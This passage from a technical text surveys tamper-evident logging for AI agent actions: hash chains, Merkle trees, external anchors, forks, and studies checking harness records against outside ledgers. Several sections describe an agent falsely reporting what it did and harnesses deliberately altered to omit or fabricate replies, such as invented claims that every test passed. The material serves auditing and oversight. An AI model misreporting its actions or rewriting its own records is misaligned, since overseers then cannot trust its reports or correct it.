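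The scheme that later work on logs most often starts from is the one Schneier and Kelsey described in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a 1998 conference paper whose journal version is Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere begin with a shared key $A_1$. For each entry $j$, the logger computes a tag and then replaces the key with its own hash:

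$$t_j = \mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(h_j), \qquad A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$$

It erases $A_j$ immediately. Anyone who has $A_9$ can compute $A_{10}$, but nobody can run the hash function backwards to get $A_8$. (The full scheme adds a fixed label to the input of the hash and encrypts the entries under keys derived from $A_j$.)

Suppose an intruder takes over the firm's machine at 14:10, after entry 8. The only key on the machine is $A_9$. To change entry 6 and recompute the tags on entries 6 to 8, the intruder needs $A_6$, $A_7$ and $A_8$, which are no longer on the machine. The trusted machine still has $A_1$, so it can derive every key in turn and find the first tag that fails.

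The scheme also helps detect a missing end. If the intruder removes entries 6 to 8, the first five still verify, but the intruder can't continue the ledger or close it, because the next entry would need $A_6$. To close a ledger properly, the logger writes a final record and then erases its last key. The trusted machine also learns at the start that the ledger exists, so an intruder can't delete the whole file and pretend it never existed.

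Anyone who holds $A_1$ can forge every entry. In one of Schneier and Kelsey's examples, the logger is an electronic wallet and the trusted machine belongs to a bank, so the person holding the wallet never has the bank's copy of $A_1$. If the software firm keeps $A_1$ itself, the scheme protects the ledger from the intruder but not from the firm. A customer who distrusts the firm would want an outsider to hold $A_1$, and would also want some assurance that the harness erased the old keys without copying them first.

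Holt and Seamons (2005), in *Logcrypt*, used public-key signatures to separate writing the log from checking it. The logger can periodically create a new key pair, sign the new public key with the old private key, and then erase the old private key. An auditor can follow the series of public keys without holding any secret. However, the customer still has to trust that the harness erased its old private keys and kept no copies.

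No version of the scheme protects entries written after a full takeover. Schneier and Kelsey note that the machine will then write whatever the attacker wants. If the attacker had taken over before entry 4, entries 4 to 8 could all be false and still have correct tags. The chain doesn't show when the takeover happened, so an investigator has to date it from other evidence, such as login records on the database server, and treat later entries as the attacker's version of events.

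Schneier and Kelsey also thought their scheme worthwhile only where the logger lacks a fast, reliable and secure connection to the trusted machine. With such a connection, the logger should send each entry as it writes it. Most AI agents need a network connection to reach the model, so for them forward security is mainly a backup for entries waiting to be sent and for periods when the connection fails. Cryptography also can't prevent deletion. To prevent it, they recommend hardware that can't erase entries, such as recordable discs or a paper printout, and they mention that the astronomer Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

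### Tagging records inside the kernel

An intruder who gets in before the logger erases the current key can still forge the latest entry. This is a practical problem on a busy computer. Linux can log system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, for example to open a file or start another program. Common logging tools queue these records for another program to write to disk. An attacker who gains full control of the machine may reach the queue while the record of the attack is still in it.

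Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a system called Nitro to win this race. It tags each record inside the kernel as the system call happens, before the record goes to the slower program outside. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs in the kernel without anyone having to rebuild it. Instead of a hash chain, Nitro keeps one running tag:

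$$T_i = T_{i-1} \oplus \mathrm{MAC}_{K_i}(m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the record at position $i$, $K_i$ is a key used only for that position, and $\oplus$ combines two values bit by bit. Moving a record changes the result because each position has a different key. Nitro derives the keys from an evolving secret and overwrites each one after use. Each processor core has its own key and running tag, so the cores don't have to wait for one another.

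Nitro addresses weaknesses in how two earlier systems store tags. QuickLog2 keeps only the final tag, so a single altered record makes the whole batch fail and the auditor can't tell where the change is. KennyLoggings stores a readable tag after every record, so an intruder can delete the newest records and put an older tag back as the current one. Nitro occasionally saves the running tag in encrypted form. An intruder can't decrypt it because Nitro has overwritten the secret used to encrypt it. The auditor can recompute the saved tags from the original secret, and the records are intact up to the last saved tag that matches.

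On everyday applications, including the Firefox browser and the Nginx web server, Nitro performed 2 to 10 times better than the competing systems, measured by the extra processor time that logging required. Under stress tests the advantage was 10 to 25 times. Zhao and colleagues also report that other systems lost 31% to 98% of their log data, but their detailed results show that this range belongs to QuickLog2 alone:

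| System | Tamper-evident | Share of log data lost in seven stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31–98% |
| eAudit-SEC | Yes | 10–52% |
| eAudit | No | 0–5% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2% |

QuickLog2 relies on the standard Linux audit program, which discards records when it can't keep up. eAudit-SEC is the researchers' own attempt to add Nitro's cryptography to eAudit, a fast logger without tamper evidence, and its losses suggest that adding tags to an existing logger can make it drop many records. These figures come from the heaviest load tested, and losses in ordinary use would probably be much smaller. Still, lost data weakens tamper evidence as well as completeness. The check still passes if a system drops a record before tagging it, but if the system drops the record afterwards, the check fails just as it would if an intruder had deleted it.

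The researchers did not test Nitro on AI agents, and an agent's own ledger rarely needs such speed. The agent in the Hugging Face intrusion averaged about 2.4 actions a minute, slow enough for a harness to sign each entry before continuing. Nitro might be more useful underneath the harness. In the running example, it could record that the harness opened a network connection to the production server at 14:03, but not whether the policy check had allowed the command. Nitro also can't stop an intruder from wiping the disk, and the auditor needs the starting secret, which would also let the auditor forge records.

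### Signatures that must stay checkable

The customer might sue in 2030, and a court might examine entry 6 in 2033. By then someone may have stolen the firm's private key, or mathematicians may have broken the signature scheme. A forger could then alter entry 6, date it 12 November 2026 and give it a valid signature. The genuine signature would prove no more than the forged one unless the firm could show that the genuine one existed before the theft or the break.

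A timestamp can show that a signature was made before its signature scheme became unsafe. A time-stamping authority receives a hash, adds the current time and signs both. Before the old scheme becomes unsafe, a firm obtains a new timestamp, made with a stronger scheme, that covers the entry, its signature and any earlier timestamps. If the firm does this in 2029, a court can later check the timestamp with a scheme that is still sound and confirm that the signature existed by then. The court accepts the signature because nobody could forge signatures under the old scheme in 2029. The firm repeats the process whenever the scheme behind the newest timestamp begins to weaken. It doesn't need to timestamp each entry separately, because one timestamp on the head of the hash chain covers every entry before it.

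Under RFC 4998, a 2007 standard for such evidence, a new timestamp over the old one is enough if only the signature scheme is weakening. If the hash function is weakening, the firm must hash the original entries again with a stronger function, so it must have kept them. In both cases, it must also keep the old public keys and proof of who owned them.

Renewal works only if it happens before the old cryptography is broken, and recent discoveries suggest that firms may have less warning than they assumed. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the two companies will not publish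 their methods. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that they are restricting access to the research.

A firm therefore can't look up whether the weaknesses affect the signature scheme in its ledger, such as ECDSA in Sharif's format or RSA in K-Veritas. The announcement gives no evidence that anyone has forged a log signature, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They recommend moving to NIST's post-quantum standards, which NIST designed to resist quantum computers and which the weaknesses do not affect. The announcement also gives no reason to distrust hash chains. The NIST standards replace public-key encryption and signatures, not hash functions. One of them, SLH-DSA, builds its signatures from hash functions, and some versions use SHA-256, so if SLH-DSA is sound, SHA-256 probably is too.

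The absence of an immediate threat is less reassuring for records that must last until 2033. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, and whoever finds the same weaknesses next may not disclose them. The firm would then keep trusting old signatures after someone had learned to forge them. It is safer to sign new entries with a NIST post-quantum standard and to put a post-quantum timestamp on existing chain heads now. The two companies have moved their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they and six others, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, backed the US government's call for everyone to migrate as soon as possible.

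The label "post-quantum" does not guarantee that a signature scheme is secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026, researchers using one of the company's models found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems. But a firm that had adopted HAWK early would now have to renew its signatures, and could do so in an orderly way only if it had recorded the scheme used for each entry.

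## Committing the ledger to outsiders

Anyone who controls the firm's machine and signing key can rebuild the ledger so that it passes every check. The customer can therefore catch a change to entry 6 only by comparing the ledger with an older record that the firm couldn't rewrite. The old chain head, `16e4...`, is enough if someone outside the firm received it before the firm rewrote the ledger. An anchor is a chain head or other summary hash placed where the operator can't change it.

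Halo-record, Kuan's open-source recorder, uses a simple anchor. As Zorz describes it, a witness outside the firm saves the current number of records and the latest hash from time to time. In the running example, these are 8 and `16e4...`. If the firm later produces a ledger of five entries, the customer can tell that three are missing. If it produces eight entries that end in a different hash, at least one has changed. If the ledger has grown, the customer can use the count to find the entry that should have the hash `16e4...`. This check covers only records that existed when the witness saved the count, not events that the harness never recorded, although Zorz presents the witness as the way to show that no records are missing.

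A witness run by the firm is of little use to the customer, since the firm could rewrite the witness's numbers along with the ledger. The Internet-Draft *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes rules for logs that stay private while short signed summaries go to outside witnesses. Under these rules, a witness run by the log's operator counts only as a replica.

### A tree over the eight entries

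A chain head is awkward for proving a single entry. Suppose the firm wants to show the customer only entry 6. The customer holds the head, which the harness computed from entry 8 and the hash before it, so the customer also needs entries 7 and 8 to connect entry 6 to the head. With a real ledger, the firm might have to hand over millions of later entries, some of them about other customers.

A Merkle tree, which takes its name from the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. The logging software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains:

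```
                     root
               /              \
           1-4                  5-8
         /     \              /     \
      1-2       3-4        5-6       7-8
     /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
    1     2   3     4    5     6   7     8
```

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates with which websites prove their identity, uses such trees. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the hash of an entry and the hash of a pair as follows:

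$$\text{entry hash} = H(0 \,\|\, e_i), \qquad \text{pair hash} = H(1 \,\|\, \text{left} \,\|\, \text{right})$$

The leading byte, 0 or 1, distinguishes entries from pairs. Without it, someone could join two hashes from the middle of the tree and pass them off as an entry.

An inclusion proof is the shortest list of hashes that lets a reader compute the root from one entry. For entry 6, the list has three hashes: those of entry 5, the pair 7-8 and the group 1-4. The customer, who already has the root, receives entry 6 with this list and takes four steps:

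1. Hash entry 6.
2. Combine the hash of entry 5 with the result, which gives the hash of the pair 5-6.
3. Combine that with the hash of the pair 7-8, which gives the hash of the group 5-8.
4. Combine the hash of the group 1-4 with that, which gives the root, and compare it with the root received on 12 November.

If the firm has changed `db-prod` to `db-test`, step 1 gives a different hash, and nobody knows how to choose three other hashes that would still lead to the same root.

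With SHA-256, this proof takes 96 bytes, and doubling the size of the ledger adds one hash. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, an agent recorder that uses a Merkle tree instead of a hash chain. At 10,000 entries, its proofs take 448 bytes, or fourteen hashes. Crosby and Wallach (2009) showed in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that the advantage over a chain grows with the log. For a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million, their prototype returned a proof of about 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

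A recorder can also use both structures. In the Flight Recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues chain the individual entries and build a tree over every hundred of them, a batch they call an epoch. They then link each epoch's Merkle root $M_t$ to the epoch before it:

$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

The firm shares only $R_t$ with outsiders. If someone deletes a whole epoch, the next epoch will link to one the firm cannot produce.

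An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the ledger, but not that the firm has handed over every entry that matters. Crosby and Wallach address this by adding labels to the tree. The harness could flag each delete on a production host as it writes the entry. Every node above a flagged entry also gets a flag, and the hashes cover the flags. When the customer asks for all such deletes, the firm supplies the flagged entries, along with the hash and flag status of each branch it leaves out. The customer can then check that no omitted branch is flagged. This check relies on the harness to set the flags correctly.

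### Proving that the ledger only grew

Suppose the firm sent the customer one root after entry 6 and another after entry 8. The two roots look unrelated, so the customer can't tell from them alone whether the first six entries are the same under both. A consistency proof lets the customer check this without revealing any entries. Here it consists of the hashes of the group 1-4, the pair 5-6 and the pair 7-8.

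The customer combines 1-4 with 5-6, which should give the old root. It then combines 5-6 with 7-8, and combines 1-4 with that result, which should give the new root. If both match, the firm added two entries and did not change the first six. If it had changed entry 6 in between, the two roots would require different hashes for 5-6, but the proof contains only one.

Crosby and Wallach designed these proofs for a log whose keeper nobody trusts, and they insist that somebody has to request them, because a keeper who knows that nobody will ever check a particular root can alter the entries under it without risk. A hash chain requires every auditor to receive every event between two heads, while a tree lets an auditor request short proofs for a random sample of roots, which will almost certainly catch a firm that tampers regularly. Halo-record's witness stores a count and a head, which doesn't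 allow this kind of sampling, so somebody has to go through every entry between the old head and the new one to confirm that the new one extends the old.

### Forks

A reader can use a consistency proof to compare only the roots they have. Suppose the firm keeps two ledgers, and entry 6 names `db-prod` in the one it shows its insurer and `db-test` in the one it shows the customer. Both ledgers have valid hashes and signatures, and the firm can produce consistency proofs for each. This is a fork, and the insurer and the customer can detect it only by comparing their roots with each other.

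Certificate Transparency has the same weakness. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log could show different histories to different clients, and they conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave remedies to other specifications. Crosby and Wallach suggest two remedies. Readers can pass the roots they receive to auditors, who compare them, or the keeper can publish each root where everyone sees the same one.

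Mih assigns this task to witnesses that keep a record of what they have seen. The operator sends each witness a checkpoint, a signed summary containing the log's current size and hash and the size and hash from the previous checkpoint. Before countersigning, the witness checks that the previous checkpoint is the last one it accepted and that entries have only been added to the log since. If either check fails, the witness must refuse to sign and treat the failure as evidence that someone altered the log, never as an error to retry. A firm keeping two ledgers would then have to deceive or control every witness that the insurer or the customer might consult.

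Mih concedes that witnesses can't rule out a second log under a different name. The firm could send one log to witnesses and keep another, with more embarrassing records, to itself. The customer's contract should therefore specify which log the firm will use for which agents, so that an action missing from that log is at least a breach of contract.

### Where to put the anchor

Anchors differ in whom the customer has to trust and in what remains if the firm goes bankrupt or stops cooperating. Usually only a hash remains, which can confirm entries that someone else has kept but can't restore lost ones.

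**Write-once storage** prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file for a set period after it is saved. Unlike the other options, it usually holds the entries themselves. But the firm normally runs or rents the storage, so the customer must trust the firm's administrators and the storage provider. If the firm disappears, the entries may last only until the provider closes the account.

A customer or auditor can keep the chain head. Emailing the count and the hash takes almost no effort, and the customer needs to trust only itself. A court might suspect the customer of making up the hash, so the firm should sign it. If the firm disappears, the customer still has the head and any entries it requested.

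**Signed digest files** summarize batches of logs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses them for CloudTrail, which logs activity in a customer's cloud account. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, the service delivers a digest every hour that lists that hour's log files and their hashes. Each digest also includes the previous digest's signature. AWS signs the digests with its own private key and stores them and the logs in the account holder's storage. The software firm could therefore delete its CloudTrail files but couldn't forge replacements. AWS provides a command that detects changed or deleted files, but turning the feature on doesn't run it, and AWS notes that it checks only log files listed in a digest.

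The customer has to trust AWS, which is reasonable unless AWS is a party to the dispute. CloudTrail wouldn't contain entry 6, because it logs calls to AWS services, not commands sent directly to a database server. The firm could copy CloudTrail's design for its agent's ledger, but if it signed the digests itself, it could also sign replacements. Outsiders would need to receive each digest as the firm produced it, and only their copies would outlast the firm.

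**A time-stamping authority** can date a chain head under the RFC 3161 standard. The customer has to trust the authority's key and clock. A 15:00 timestamp shows that the head existed by then, but it doesn't show that the head was the only one. A firm with two ledgers could get a valid timestamp for each. Timestamps remain available after the firm closes if someone else has copies.

**Transparency logs** are append-only logs that an outside organisation runs for many users. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a public one called Rekor, where the firm could register a signature over each chain head. Sigstore announced the current version in *Rekor v2 GA*, and its *Releases* page dates that version to October 2025. A release the following month enabled witnesses. One of NVIDIA's tools registers its signatures in Rekor by default, according to the company's *Rekor v2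 Signing*.

Rekor has some practical limits as an anchor. The current version no longer timestamps entries, so Sigstore requires clients to get timestamps from a separate authority. Oversight's *Replacing the Custom Merkle Log with Sigstore Rekor v2*, a developer's account of moving to the service, reports that a new log replaces the current one about every six months, although the old one stays readable. Rekor also doesn't supply inclusion proofs on request, so the firm should save the proof it receives at registration. Clients have to allow at least 20 seconds for a submission, which is fine for an hourly chain head but slow if the firm submits every entry.

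The IETF's SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is a more general design. A transparency service checks the signature on a statement, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt that anyone can verify offline. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) allows the firm to submit a hash instead of the content. The firm can also register the same statement with several services, so a reader has to trust only one of the services that issued receipts. The architecture requires each service to show everyone the same history but does not specify how.

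The architecture became a proposed standard in June 2026. In late November, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed the programming interface as awaiting publication. The page also listed 39 related documents, many of them individual proposals for recording what AI agents do, including Mih's. A firm can build on the architecture now, but there is no agreed format for agent records that use it.

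**A public blockchain** is a shared record that many independent computers maintain and anyone can read. The Flight Recorder sends each epoch's root to a program on the blockchain, which stores it with a link to the previous root, the sender's address, the epoch number and the time. The customer has to trust that the blockchain keeps running and that its participants don't rewrite settled history. If the firm closes, the root remains on the blockchain, but the entries and any keys needed to decrypt them are lost unless the firm has arranged for someone else to keep them.

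| Anchor | Whom the customer must trust | What remains if the firm disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The firm's administrators and the storage provider | Full entries, while the account stays open |
| Customer or auditor | Itself, or the auditor | The head and any entries it copied |
| Signed digest files | Whoever holds the signing key | Copies that outsiders received |
| Time-stamping authority | The authority's key and clock | Timestamps that outsiders hold |
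| Transparency log | The log's operator and its witnesses | The registered hash, while the log stays readable |
| Public blockchain | The blockchain's participants as a group | The root |

### What the Flight Recorder tests found

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each layer of protection contributes. They built five versions of their recorder: plain JSON, structured entries, structured entries with a hash chain, the same with a Merkle tree over every hundred entries, and finally the same with each epoch's root on a blockchain. A program generated a log of 10,000 synthetic agent actions. The researchers then edited, deleted or reordered entries, or forked the log, at ten positions: eight spread through the log and the last two entries. No version raised a false alarm. The detection rates were:

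| Attack | Plain or structured log | Hash chain | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% detection rate means the chain caught changes at nine positions out of ten. It missed only changes to the final entry, because no later entry stores its hash. Testing random positions would have given a rate close to 100%, but the final entry deserves the extra weight because an attacker is especially likely to want to change it.

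The tree caught changes to the final entry because the software had already saved that entry's hash when it closed the epoch. That epoch had closed only because the log's 10,000 entries fill exactly one hundred epochs. In the running example, the agent stopped after eight entries, so a recorder that waited for a hundred would have had no root. Recorders should therefore also close an epoch when a run ends. The test also assumes that the attacker leaves the saved hashes alone. Zhang concedes that someone with full control of the machine could rebuild PunkGo's tree, and the same is true of any tree whose root never leaves the machine.

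For the fork test, the researchers recorded one history with anchors and a second through another recorder, then compared the second history's roots with the anchored ones. Different entries give different roots, so the 100% detection rate confirms that the software works but is weak evidence of how often people would catch forks in practice, which depends on whether anyone compares the roots.

The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per entry, compared with 20 for plain JSON logging. The protection therefore added about 28 microseconds, which is negligible when a model takes seconds to reply. Closing an epoch took about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare and sign the blockchain transaction, and a production system could do this in the background. Each entry took 512 bytes, 36 more than a structured entry without this protection. The results were similar on the five real coding-agent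 traces, which contained 38 actions in all, with about 14 microseconds of added delay.

For the cost of anchoring, they sent 100 transactions to a test version of Base, a second-layer blockchain, which processes transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum. Blockchains charge for computation in units called gas, and each anchor used 91,800 units on average. They assumed an Ethereum gas price of 30 gwei (billionths of an ether) and an ether price of $2,500, which gives the cost of one anchor:

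$$91{,}800 \times 30 \times 10^{-9} \times \$2{,}500 \approx \$6.89$$

Anchoring 100,000 entries in epochs of 100 takes 1,000 anchors, which would cost $6,885 on Ethereum. On a second-layer blockchain, with an assumed gas price 3,000 times lower, it would cost $2.30. The amount of gas was measured, but the dollar figures are projections that change with the prices of gas and ether.

### How long entries stay unprotected

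Whoever controls the machine can rewrite any entry made since the last anchor until the next one goes out. The harness wrote entry 6 at 14:03, and the customer noticed the missing orders about an hour later. If the firm anchored its ledger every hour on the hour, it sent out the head covering entry 6 at 15:00, a few minutes before the complaint. If it anchored only at midnight, it had almost nine hours after the complaint to rewrite the entry.

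More frequent anchors shorten this window but cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated the trade-off for 100,000 entries, assuming one entry per second:

| Entries per anchor | Unprotected window | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Many agents work more slowly than this. At 2.4 actions a minute, the average in the Hugging Face intrusion, the $2.30 option would leave entries exposed for up to about 42 minutes instead of 100 seconds. Anchoring at fixed time intervals makes more sense for these agents. At this rate of activity, one anchor a minute would cost about $96 per 100,000 entries on a second-layer blockchain, or roughly $100 a month.

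A schedule also makes delays visible. A firm that has just deleted a database might hold back the next anchor to give itself time to alter the ledger. Mih requires operators who publish checkpoints to declare the longest interval between them, so a late checkpoint is a warning sign. The window is then the declared interval plus the time the witness takes to respond. Somebody still has to watch for late checkpoints, and a delay caused by a network failure looks the same at first as a deliberate one.

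The firm could also anchor the chain before dangerous actions. After entry 5, the harness could send the chain head to a witness and wait for a reply before running the delete. This would add a short delay to a few commands, but it would give the customer independent evidence that the harness recorded the policy decision before the database server received the command.

### Whether a blockchain is worth using

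Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is the only anchor that lets strangers settle a dispute without having agreed in advance whom to trust. Their experiments don't test this claim. They compare five kinds of anchor in a table, but the blockchain was the only external one they built and measured. They report that only the blockchain version allowed a neutral third party to verify the record, but the versions they compared it with had no outside anchor. A timestamp or a transparency log might have done as well, and the researchers leave that comparison to future work.

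The blockchain also needs some advance agreement, because a verifier has to know which address belongs to the firm. The researchers suggest that the firm publish the address in a signed document. If the firm sends two different roots for the same epoch from that address, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. But unless the customer had already recorded the right address, the firm could anchor a second ledger from another address and reveal whichever ledger suited it. A public transparency log is similar. The firm can register its chain heads there without asking the customer, who can decide later whether to trust the log's operator and witnesses.

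The researchers recommend blockchains only for some cases. They grant that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or a time-stamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. In the running example, the firm's contract with its customer could require the firm to send a signed chain head every hour to the customer and one outside witness, and to keep a copy of the entries with a third party. Two companies whose agents deal with each other without a contract have a better reason to use a blockchain, but each would still need to record the other's address before anything went wrong.

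## Why an intact ledger can still be incomplete or false

If the customer's check against the chain head from 12 November passes, nobody has changed the entries since the firm sent out that head. But the harness may have written false entries or left some out, and an anchor preserves whatever the harness wrote.

A false record can come from the model, the harness or the operator. Receipts that the model can't forge expose the model's false statements. Detecting a harness's false records requires a record that the harness didn't write, and detecting an operator's requires one that the operator can't rewrite, such as a copy held by the model provider or by the service that received the call.

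### False reports from the model

The model's false statement in entry 8 is easy to catch because entries 6 and 7 contradict it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that automates this comparison. After each tool call, the harness writes a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and a few key facts from the output. It tags the receipt with a message authentication code (MAC), whose key the model never sees. Another program then compares the model's reply with the receipts. It warns the user if the model cites a nonexistent receipt or contradicts a real one, for example by reporting five emails when the tool found three. In the running example, a receipt that listed the host as `db-prod` would have let this program flag entry 8 before the developer read it.

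Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 constructed replies in four languages, two-thirds of them with a planted falsehood. NabaOS caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a tool had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It raised false alarms on 4% of clean replies and added less than 15 milliseconds per reply. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six types of falsehood average only 87%, even though each type was equally common. Falsehoods in real use may also be subtler than planted ones. To catch inferences presented as facts, NabaOS relies partly on the model to label its own claims accurately.

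The receipts do not protect against the harness, because it holds the key. PunkGo, the recorder that Zhang built around a Merkle tree, has a related weakness. The agent's software carries out each command and then submits an account of it. PunkGo checks only the account's format before adding it to the tree, so if the software submitted `db-test`, PunkGo would record `db-test`. Zhang accepts this limitation and compares PunkGo to Certificate Transparency, whose logs record that an authority issued a certificate but do not check whether the certificate is correct.

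Zhang also argues that PunkGo's ledger is complete in the narrow sense that it has an entry for every action that passes the permission check and fits the agent's budget. In one test, an agent submitted twenty actions, five of them outside its permissions. PunkGo recorded only the fifteen permitted actions, and Zhang counts this as a pass. An investigator would probably want to see the five refused attempts most of all. Zhang answers that each attempt uses some of the agent's budget, which limits probing. But the published design checks permissions before it deducts from the budget, so a refused attempt seems to use none of it.

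### A harness that writes its own record

The harness is harder to check because it usually writes the whole record. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and found none. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept an append-only log written by the harness. In one of those three, the harness also computed the log's checksum.

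A language model read each framework's source code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company repeated the audit and also found none. People rechecked some of the other verdicts but not these, so only the two models' readings support this finding. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

The researchers then tested whether a hash chain would make a record more truthful. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, an open-source coding agent, and made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a paragraph that the model had never produced, reporting that every test passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because aider computed the hashes after falsifying the text. A ledger that the researchers kept outside the harness exposed the falsification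 in all 28.

SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, leaves some model replies out of its records even when no one tampers with them. If a model sends more than one tool call in a reply, or an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, the harness rejects the reply and asks again. The record it then saves contains neither the reply nor the rejection. SWE-agent rejected replies in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The records of these runs contain nothing false, but they don't show that anything is missing.

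SWE-agent never ran the refused calls, so its list of completed actions is still correct, but the lost text is evidence of what the model tried to do. If the agent in the running example had first proposed deleting three databases and the harness had refused, an investigator would want to know. Such losses were uncommon in other harnesses. The researchers compared 365 unaltered records with their outside ledger and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

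### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot a falsified record from its content. They copied 115 records and changed each copy by removing, rewriting or adding one passage. They refined the changes until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably pick out the altered one. Three models and a panel of twenty people then judged the copies one at a time, with three people voting on each.

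| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged two in five clean records as altered. The human readers were volunteers the researchers knew, and professional investigators or newer models might do better. But it is hard to see how any reader could notice a missing reply that leaves no trace. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 answered no for 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek answered no for 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones.

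Given the record of a run, the same models correctly named the fault in the code 74% to 91% of the time, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. But when asked which of the passages they quoted rested on more than the agent's own words, the models overstated the share that did by 18 to 55 percentage points. An investigator who uses a model to review a ledger should therefore check separately who wrote each passage the model relies on.

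### Comparing two accounts

A second writer is a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same events. A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so Dai and colleagues placed a second writer at both points. A proxy (a program that passes messages between the harness and the model) logged every request and reply. Other software logged each process that started and each file that changed. The researchers chained these entries and had a public service timestamp the latest one.

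The comparison works on pieces of text: the model's replies, the arguments of its tool calls, and the tool outputs that the harness sends back to the model. Let $L$ be the pieces in the outside ledger and $R$ the pieces in the harness's record. The comparison produces two lists:

$$L \setminus R: \text{ in the ledger but not the record} \qquad\quad R \setminus L: \text{ in the record but not the ledger}$$

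Omissions appear in the left-hand list and inventions in the right-hand one. If the harness had changed `db-prod` to `db-test` in entry 4, the original command would appear on the left and the altered one on the right. The software only looks for matching text, so nobody has to judge whether an entry looks suspicious. Each log format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines that splits the file into pieces. It also needs a short list of exemptions for text that the harness may legitimately write itself, such as an error message.

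The researchers tested the comparison under increasingly strict conditions:

| Test | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 runs, used to write the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek runs, read one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand; 1 with later ones added |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

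The GPT-5.5 test is the strongest evidence because the researchers committed to the rules and exemptions before the runs. The comparison reported omissions in 15 of the 84 clean records, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent really had dropped. The software also flagged all 199 clean records that the researchers compared with the ledgers of the wrong runs, so the absence of false alarms doesn't mean the rules were too lenient to flag anything.

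Most of the 37 false alarms in the DeepSeek runs occurred because the harness recorded the output of the run's last tool call but never sent it to the model, so it never reached the proxy. The researchers had exempted such outputs beforehand for one log format, and they extended the exemption to two more after reading the records. In a real dispute, an auditor who did this would look biased. The firm and its customer should therefore agree on the exemptions in advance and test them on ordinary runs.

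The researchers asked a model that knew the rules to get fabrications past the comparison. It found one gap, which they then closed.

A harness can also pass false results to the model. If it reports that a failed command succeeded, the proxy will log the same false result that appears in the record. Dai and colleagues created this case by changing a failing test result to a passing one before the model saw it. The log of model traffic contained the false result, but the process log contained the exit code, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded. The exit codes exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, with no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

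The output of the last tool call never goes back to the model, so if a harness rewrites that output, the second writer can compare it only with the exit code, which shows whether the program failed but not what it printed. The comparison also ignores the prompts that the harness writes. The study covered five coding harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so it isn't clear how many exemptions an agent that works for weeks would need.

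The outside ledger requires a modest amount of storage. On the GPT-5.5 runs, it needed about 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked. The researchers used 2.78 times as much because they kept every version of the files that two of the harnesses rewrite in full at every step.

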